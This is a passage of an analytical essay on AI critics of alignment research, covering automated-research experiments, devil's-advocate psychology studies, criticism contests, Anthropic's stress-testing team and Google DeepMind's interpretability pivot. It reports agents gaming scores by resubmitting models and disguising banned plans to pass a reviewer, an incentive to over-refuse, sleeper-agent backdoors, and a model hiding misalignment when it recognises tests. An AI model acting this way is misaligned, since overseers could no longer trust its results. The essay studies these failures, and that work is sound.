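This seems to conflict with the weak-to-strong result, where different starting points helped a lot. One possible explanation is that sycophancy, unlike the weak-to-strong problem, already has a standard remedy in the literature. Of the agents' methods for sycophancy, 98% were versions of that remedy, so there may have been little to gain from looking elsewhere. The guidance also differed, since Wen and colleagues gave their agents vague directions and Chen and colleagues gave theirs detailed plans. The studies also used different models, and the weak-to-strong result may have been partly luck.

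The more important limitation is that people made the biggest decisions, including which benchmarks to use, before either group of runs began. They read about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each benchmark to check that it measured the right behaviour, picked models with room to improve and set the limits on lost capability. The experiment compares two ways of searching for a method to meet a given target. A researcher who thought the deception benchmarks should also cover misleading omissions could not submit that idea, because the form was for training methods.

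In the same study, gains on the benchmark a team optimised mostly did not carry over to other benchmarks. One team optimised a single benchmark for prompt injection (in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing). Its winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2.0% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third (−11.9%). Three larger teams, of eight agents each, optimised single benchmarks for jailbreaks. Each improved on its own benchmark, but the winning methods' average change on refusal benchmarks the teams had not seen was close to zero.

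Two of the three jailbreak benchmarks also rewarded models for refusing more requests in general. On one, HarmBench, methods that failed a check for excessive refusals closed 80.1% of the gap on average, compared with 28.6% for methods that passed. Without that check, which people added, agents would have had a strong incentive to build a model that refuses nearly everything.

In these experiments, the choice of benchmarks determined whether the methods worked elsewhere, while the choice of starting idea had no measurable effect. The study didn't test agents that chose their own benchmarks, so it provides no evidence on whether people choose them better than agents do.

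### What the score left out

Chen and colleagues also used Petri audits to test whether high scores meant better behaviour. In Petri, one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour from another, and a judge rates the worst of it from 1 (safest) to 10. For two failures, they audited methods from different places on the agents' leaderboard.

| Place on the leaderboard | Deception audit | Prompt injection audit |
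|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement in the audits came in the bottom half of the leaderboard. Beyond that point, the agents kept raising the benchmark score, but behaviour in the audits hardly changed. Chen and colleagues offer three possible reasons. The benchmarks may provide no further useful signal, the small models may already be about as safe as they can get in 30 minutes of training, or behaviour may still be improving, but too slowly for an experiment with four methods per failure to detect.

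If the first explanation is right, the agents spent the later part of their runs improving a score that no longer measured what people cared about. They could not notice this because they did not see the audit results. An agenda critic would need to see both the scores and the audit results during a run, while people could still change the benchmarks.

The benchmarks and audits gave conflicting results in another experiment. Chen and colleagues ran extra teams whose agents could train a method only if an AI judge found it surprising enough. On sycophancy, the winning method scored higher on the benchmark but did worse in the audits, where it barely beat the untrained model. On power seeking, the benchmark score stayed about the same and the audit results improved a lot. A developer looking only at the benchmarks would have kept the worse method for sycophancy and missed the improvement on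 power seeking.

The check on general ability was also looser than it sounds. With the reported method, scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These drops passed the check because, with a few hundred test questions, it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. A person had to decide whether losses of that size were acceptable.

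The experiment closest to the plan with Agent N and Agent N+1 used Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 could only write training data, and it optimised the audit score directly across all ten failures. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best closed 65% of the safety gap with only about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues caution that this result covers only the ten failures they chose to measure, so it does not show that the model is nearly as aligned overall. The 65% probably also overstates the improvement because the audit was both the target and the measure of success.

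Agents broke the rules in 39 of the 1,601 methods that Chen and colleagues examined. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a lucky score. In eight, an agent disguised a banned plan to try to get it past the program that reviewed its proposals. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard. These agents again used what they knew about weaknesses in the scoring to raise their scores.

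### Open-ended questions

In the Anthropic studies, agents could see from a score which ideas had worked. Wen and colleagues suggest that diverse attempts might therefore substitute for research taste. Most research questions have no such score, and results are much weaker when agents have to judge their own progress.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to a leading conference. One question was about the personas of language models, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles the data it was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and GPU time to answer each question in a conference-quality paper. The original authors then graded the agents' papers on a six-point scale.

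The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed their own computing problems. The human researchers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Before the experiment, twelve colleagues had estimated the chance of at least a weak accept, with a median of 30%. Nine of eleven had wrongly expected the agents to hit engineering errors they could not get past.

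The agents gave up on good ideas too early. They tested their most ambitious hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, took the poor results as decisive, and settled for something less interesting. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to one approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The agents also had an AI reviewer, which pointed out much of what was wrong. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper on tables, objected that the agent had tried a few signals and concluded that no such signal could work. The AI reviewer had written that the failure of six hand-designed statistics did not establish this. On the personas paper, the human and AI reviewers both complained that the agent had hand-picked the traits it studied. The AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision.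 The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a better design.

This is the most direct evidence so far about what happens after an AI critic finds a serious flaw in research. The reviews contained both serious and minor objections, many of them minor, and the agents gave them similar weight. Tests of how well models rate one argument at a time would not show this problem. A research team with a long list of AI objections could make the same mistake, so a critic would be much more useful if it identified which objection should stop the project instead of just including it in the list.

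The AI reviewer deserves limited credit. As Kirgis and colleagues note, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive. The AI reviews were also too generous, mostly calling the papers weak rejects.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. The graders had also spent months on their own answers, which may have made them less receptive to a different approach. One of them, David Africa, had already argued that strategic judgement would be hard to automate, and some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. To guard against these biases, Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews and whatever records they could share without exposing the unpublished paper. They also repeated the study on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different set of tools, and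 saw most of the same failures. That agent did find a real dataset, but it spent its whole model budget in a little over two days.

Stronger models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. The results so far suggest that agents can carry out research well before they can tell when to abandon a line of work, which would be a large part of an agenda critic's job.

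### Whether any agent changed its question

None of the three projects describes an agent that told its developers the metric was wrong and proposed a better one, though such a run may exist elsewhere. The agents also had little reason to try. In the Anthropic studies, a better benchmark would not have raised an agent's score, because the server scored only predictions or trained models.

The agent working on tables came closest. People had asked it to design a detector, and after its early attempts failed, it argued that no such detector could exist. Changing the question like this is sometimes right, but the agent had tried six approaches in the first fourteen hours and had about 110 hours left. The task also required a paper and gave the agent no way to report failure, so it may have chosen the only conclusion it could publish.

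Anthropic and OpenAI both say that people still choose the research direction. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it had picked weak-to-strong supervision because the problem has a single objective measure of success, which most alignment problems lack. It also said that human oversight remained essential. OpenAI said in September that people set its research priorities. Anthropic's 26% figure for work that Claude leads is consistent with these statements, because the figure does not cover who decided that a task was worth doing. All of this comes from the companies' own accounts.

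Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and running experiments to designing evaluations. As directions for future research, Chen and colleagues propose two ways for AI systems to help design them. One is a program that takes a few examples of a newly discovered failure and builds a realistic test for it. The other is a model that forecasts failures nobody has a benchmark for yet. Developers could train it on past generations of AI systems, giving it what they knew about one generation and having it predict the failures in the next. It could then suggest what to measure before the agents start optimising.

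## What human critics and red teams have changed

People assigned each other to find fault with plans long before AI systems could do it. Psychologists have studied how an assigned critic affects a group, funders have paid outsiders to attack their views, and Anthropic employs a team to look for holes in its own safety work. Google DeepMind has published its reasons for changing an agenda, so we can ask how much its critics influenced the change.

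### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether it matters if the person arguing against a group's preferred view is a sincere dissenter or a devil's advocate assigned to the role, when both make the same arguments.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one such experiment. Each participant considered a compensation case and read arguments that seemed to come from the rest of her group but that the experimenters had written in advance. On the first ballot she learned that two others shared her preference for low compensation. In one condition a third person, B, agreed too. In the others B argued for high compensation, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were identical in both cases. Each participant then listed her thoughts, and the researchers counted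 them and separated her own ideas from paraphrases of what she had read.

In an early comparison of devil's advocates with sincere dissenters, people who faced a devil's advocate seemed mainly to think of more support for the view they already held. This might have been because they did not know what the advocate really believed. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) therefore tested three kinds of advocate: one who participants knew agreed with the assigned position, one who they knew disagreed with it, and one whose view they did not know. This time the study measured the quantity and quality of the solutions that participants proposed, and the sincere dissenter did better than all three advocates.

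The first advocate openly held the assigned view but was still less effective than a sincere dissenter, so the assignment itself seems to have weakened the effect. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that a person who really disagrees with you stimulates your thinking, and that you can't argue in the same way with someone who is pretending. She also says that a lone challenger frees other people from the majority even when the challenger is wrong.

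Older research is more favourable to the devil's advocate. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) report that Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. Valacich and Schwenk, in a paper on groups that meet in person or by computer, also discuss dialectical inquiry, in which critics build a rival plan on opposing assumptions. They report that past studies found both techniques more effective than relying on expert advice without any conflict. This does not contradict Nemeth, because an assigned critic can be better than no critic and still worse than a colleague who sincerely disagrees.

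Stone, Sivitanides and Magro ran the experiment closest to reviewing an agenda, reported in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*. They gave 25 groups a complex planning task with no clear structure. Groups using devil's advocacy produced higher-quality assumptions than groups using dialectical inquiry, but took longer to finish their plans. Good assumptions are much of what a developer would want from an agenda critic. But every group used one of the two techniques, so the study can't show how much better either was than ordinary discussion.

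Real disagreement also has drawbacks. De Dreu and Weingart cite an experiment by Schulz-Hardt, Mayer and Frey (2002) in which teams made better decisions when their members disagreed beforehand. But across the studies in De Dreu and Weingart's meta-analysis, teams with more conflict about the task tended to perform worse. Part of that correlation may exist because failing teams have more to argue about.

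### A critic that everyone knows is following instructions

Nemeth's result applies quite directly to AI critics, because her participants also read prepared text and differed only in what they believed about its source. A researcher who tells a model to attack an assumption and then reads its objections is in the same position as the people who faced the devil's advocate. She may spend the time thinking of replies and become more confident in the assumption than before. Giving each critic an assumption to attack could therefore make each objection easier to dismiss, even though it seemed like a practical way to get varied objections.

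A developer could reduce the problem by asking a model for its honest assessment of the agenda, without telling it to disagree, and marking any objections it raises as volunteered. Nemeth's experiments do not show whether readers would treat these objections as sincere. A study could test this by showing alignment researchers the same critique labeled as coming from a model told to object, a model that volunteered the objection, or a colleague. Half of the critiques should be wrong, to check whether a label also makes people accept more bad objections.

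An AI critic that is assigned to dissent may still help other people speak up. If a dissenter who is wrong can have this effect, the critic's mediocre objection could prompt a junior researcher to voice a better one. That would happen only if the team discussed the critique together, not if it went privately to the programme's leader.

None of these experiments measured whether a group realised it was answering the wrong question. The experimenters set the case or task, and the groups worked within it.

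### A contest for criticism

In June 2022, *Announcing a contest* (Lizka, finm and jtm, 2022) invited critical work on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good and has close ties to alignment research. The contest accepted anything from fact-checking to philosophical critiques, offered $100,000 in prizes and gave people three months to enter. It received 341 submissions and awarded a total of $120,000 to 31 of them.

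One judge read 170 of the entries and counted dozens of new points across the contest, but most people made the same points as one another, some of which dated from 2011. He thought the movement might be ignoring its critics, the critics might not be reading earlier criticism, or criticism might naturally converge on a few points. He and others planned a public list of valid criticisms, partly to find out which explanation was right. A developer with an AI critic would need a similar list.

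The judges could reward only what they recognised as good. One of them, who held minority views within effective altruism, thought important kinds of critique were still missing and passed on a suggestion for a second panel of the movement's strong opponents. *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* praised the organisers for paying for public criticism at all, but urged readers to look at what the announcement implied the organisers would not reward. Another writer later reviewed the winners and concluded that most were not criticisms of effective altruism itself.

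The contest's effects are hard to determine. One reader of the results wrote that an essay on how the movement builds its community had changed their mind more than any other post on the subject. No public account appears to link an entry to a change in an alignment agenda.

### One framing critique and its reception

One entry, *Criticism of the main framework in AI alignment*, did attack the framing of alignment research. The author accepts the usual case for the research. Future AI systems will be good at achieving their goals, which may differ from their designers' goals, so very bad outcomes are possible, and alignment research makes them less likely or less severe. But the author adds that research that makes AI systems easier to control also makes them easier for bad people to use. It therefore improves the outlook for futures shaped by uncontrolled AI and worsens the outlook for futures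 shaped by bad people.

How much this matters depends on how likely each kind of catastrophe is. Suppose a reader puts the chance of a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI at 10% and the chance of an equally bad one from bad actors at 2%, and thinks alignment research cuts the first by a fifth and raises the second by a fifth. The research then lowers the total risk by 1.6 percentage points (2 − 0.4). A reader who swaps the 10% and the 2% would conclude that the same research raises the total risk by 1.6 points. The author acknowledges that the argument alone can't show whether the research is good or bad overall.

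The proposed alternative is to build AI systems that develop their own values by thinking critically, as people do, and to use them for moral progress. These systems might notice injustices that few people recognise today. They would also be less useful to a dictator, since they would not simply follow instructions. The author did not yet know how to build them and promised technical details later.

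On one forum where the essay appeared, the only discussion was an exchange between one reader and the author, and neither changed position. The reader objected that the author claimed only that the field might have a gap and then set out to fill it, and thought it would be better to spend a few hours working out whether the gap was real. The reader also doubted the remedy, arguing that dictators do not take advice from moral philosophers. The author replied that the argument was meant to be useful to people with different beliefs about the future, agreed that bad actors would not listen, and pointed out that few people once thought slavery was wrong.

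An AI critic could easily get the same reception. The critique was coherent and aimed at the field's purpose, but it named no observation that would settle the question, and the disagreement depended on probabilities that the two people could only guess. An AI critic could follow the reader's sensible advice by stating how likely it thinks the neglected outcome is and what would change its estimate. The concern was not unusual. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary commitments on catastrophic risk, came into force mainly to address serious misuse by people, though nothing suggests that the essay influenced it.

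### A funder's contest

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that has since changed its name, ran a narrower contest in 2023. Jason Schukraft writes in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the aim was to find new considerations that could change the organisation's views on when transformative AI will arrive and how much catastrophic risk it poses. The contest drew 135 submissions, and Open Philanthropy awarded a total of $225,000 to six of them. According to *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, the judges looked for essays that changed their beliefs, although they did not endorse every conclusion in the winning entries and thought another panel might have chosen differently.

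Judging essays by whether they change beliefs is a good idea because it rewards objections that affect a decision-maker, but it can also reward persuasive mistakes. When a reader asked how much the winning essays had changed the organisation's views, a staff member answered that even the judges had not changed theirs very much. The contest's design can't show whether this was because the views were sound, the essays were weak, or the judges were hard to persuade.

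Every entry had to answer one of the organisation's own questions, so an essay arguing that timelines and total risk were the wrong things to ask about would not have met this requirement. If a developer gives an AI critic a list of questions and asks it to criticise the answers, the critic will be limited in the same way.

### A team employed to find fault

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which Evan Hubinger has led since early 2024, has the ongoing job of criticising the company's plans and, if its alignment strategy will not work, proving it. Other staff run the evaluations that the company's policy requires, and the team asks whether those evaluations and the company's commitments would be enough.

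Hubinger (2024), in *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, describes a team that looks for holes in two reports the company writes, one when it evaluates a model's dangerous capabilities and another when it needs safeguards against them. The team reviews both before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide what to do, which Hubinger calls a "second line of defense". The team also does research on model organisms. In the best-known example, "sleeper agents", researchers built models that inserted security flaws into code when the prompt indicated that it was the following year. Training the models to be helpful, honest and harmless did not remove the behaviour.

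This experiment is a form of criticism. Many people had worried that safety training might fail to remove deception, and the experiment gave Anthropic a model in which it did. The result doesn't show that deception would arise naturally, because the researchers put it there. Hubinger thinks such models could be used to test safety cases if developers learn to write good ones, and as evidence for pausing if they never do.

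The team has had less to say about objections outside its mandate. When Hubinger announced the team, a reader objected that language models speed up AI capabilities more than alignment because they are good at programming and terrible at philosophy. The reader thought that reversing this imbalance should count as a basic safety feature. Hubinger replied that philosophy might not matter much for near-term alignment targets, which he considered fairly straightforward. Showing that a particular technique fails would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about what alignment research needs.

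The best-documented changes came from reviews of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a trial run at a full argument that Anthropic's deployed models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe through misaligned actions. Bowman and colleagues revised the report over several rounds with the stress-testing team and METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Both groups had access to evidence that the public report leaves out. Bowman and colleagues write that the exercise led them to "substantially revise" their threat models, meaning their accounts of how a model could cause harm. The exercise also supported training changes intended to make models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

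These changes affected what the company was looking for and how it trained its models, as well as the document itself. But Bowman and colleagues credit the drafting as well as the reviews, so some of the changes might have come from writing the argument down. They did not accept every concern. In a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman said that the internal team disagreed with some of the framings but agreed with the conclusion. METR also agreed that the risk was very low.

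It is moderately reassuring that two reviewers reached the same conclusion as the authors. But they all read largely the same evidence, most of it from Anthropic, so they could all make the same mistake, for the same reasons that AI critics can. METR's independence counts for more on questions where it has its own data. When METR (2026) reviewed the report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, it also used its own measurements of the model's abilities and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions.

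METR published two reviews of that report, one of the February 11 version and one of the March 3 version, with a list of the differences. It recommended that readers use the first, which covers the report as METR originally received it. Keeping both versions lets outsiders see which statements changed during the review. A developer could do the same with an AI critic to record which objections led to changes.

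### Google DeepMind gives up on a favourite method

Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed its agenda twice in 2025, and its members have written about why. Before the changes, the team listed its two main goals as scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and studying their basic science.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller-purpose network that tries to translate a model's internal activity into concepts. At one point in its processing, a model's state is a long list of numbers, x. The SAE approximates it as

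x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ,

where each d is a fixed direction and each f says how strongly that direction is present. Training pushes nearly all the f's to zero. The hope was that each direction would stand for something a person could name, so that a few active directions would show what the model was representing.

Researchers scored sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on how closely they reproduced their input and how few directions they used. Neel Nanda's team improved these scores, but nobody knew how small the error had to be before an SAE was useful. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says he did not learn much in the first half of 2024. The work became productive once the team stopped asking whether it was on track for a complete decomposition and asked what it could do with the technique.

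Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested that question on a task with a known answer. The task was to detect harmful intent in a user's prompt, including prompts disguised by jailbreaks. They trained detectors on about 4,000 examples and tested them on about 3,850 from different datasets, with jailbreaks not seen in training. One kind of detector used a few SAE directions, and the other was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the raw numbers. The team expected the SAE detectors to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

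| Detector | On familiar kinds of prompt | On unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One SAE direction | Could not fit even the training data | Much worse |
| About 20 SAE directions | Good | Distinctly worse |

Adapting the SAEs to chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction of x also did worse on unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that the SAEs discarded information about harmful intent. The SAEs did help the team spot oddities in the data, such as formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, though simpler methods might have found these too.

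Smith and colleagues say this result was disheartening but would not have been enough by itself. They also cite negative results on other tasks and the shortage of convincing positive ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) was one of the parallel studies. Its researchers recall in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that promising results repeatedly "tricked" them at first, then disappeared when they compared SAEs with a strong alternative. Their finding is more credible because they had wanted SAEs to perform better, but it was not fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both studies.

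The team stopped giving priority to fundamental SAE research but kept SAEs as one tool among others. The immediate cause was its own failed experiments. It could run them only because it had already replaced the field's usual measure, which could have kept improving for years, with a practical task.

### From one method to the whole programme

In July 2025 Nanda told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that he no longer hoped to reverse-engineer AI models completely. In December the Google DeepMind team made this its official position in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which replaces that goal with "proxy tasks", measurable problems on current models that stand in for problems expected with future ones. An example is finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model.

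The team gives two main reasons. It was disappointed with progress, including its own, and models had become capable enough to show behaviour worth studying. Its leading example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which measured no misalignment. The model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers suppressed that recognition by altering the model's internal activity, misaligned behaviour appeared at a rate of about 8%. To do this, they used a direction calculated from a single pair of contrasting prompts. SAEs did no better, despite years of work on them. The team says this case illustrates its reasons but did not determine its decision.

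Critics had made the same case earlier. The team thanks nine people, including Buck Shlegeris, Stephen Casper and Been Kim, for making its points first and influencing its thinking. It also thanks Rohin Shah for being right about many of these points "well before we were". Shah co-authored the SAE study, so the team had access to a correct critic while it spent most of 2024 on SAEs.

These accounts suggest that criticism prepared the team to change and that the team's own experiments persuaded it. However, people tend to remember the critics who turned out to be right, and an acknowledgements section does not list the ones who were wrong. If fifty people had each urged a different change in 2023, the team would have had little reason to pick out these ten. Back-testing an AI critic on this episode would have the same problem. The objections were also already in circulation, so the AI could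 repeat them without having come up with them itself.

The team now recommends that researchers ask whether succeeding at a task would really convince them that they had made progress towards the goal. This question might have exposed the mistake sooner, because the team could not have answered with a clear yes for the reconstruction error of SAEs. An AI critic could ask it about every metric in an agenda without unusual insight into the field. The team also advises researchers to limit open-ended exploration to about two weeks and then talk to someone outside the project. An AI critic could stand in for that person, although it would need to know when the work deserved more time.

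The new agenda has already drawn criticism of its framing. One commenter argued that the most important discoveries rarely have a foreseeable use, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin choosing only projects that would be useful within ten years. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that a field judged by its performance on tasks will keep whatever methods beat simple alternatives and stop trying to understand models. The Google DeepMind team behind the agenda reports that Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which it considers unusually successful, uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. One of that group's projects began with the vague question of what a model's assistant character is, and might have made no progress if the researchers had started with a measurable task. Google DeepMind's researchers disagree about how much of this exploratory work the field needs.
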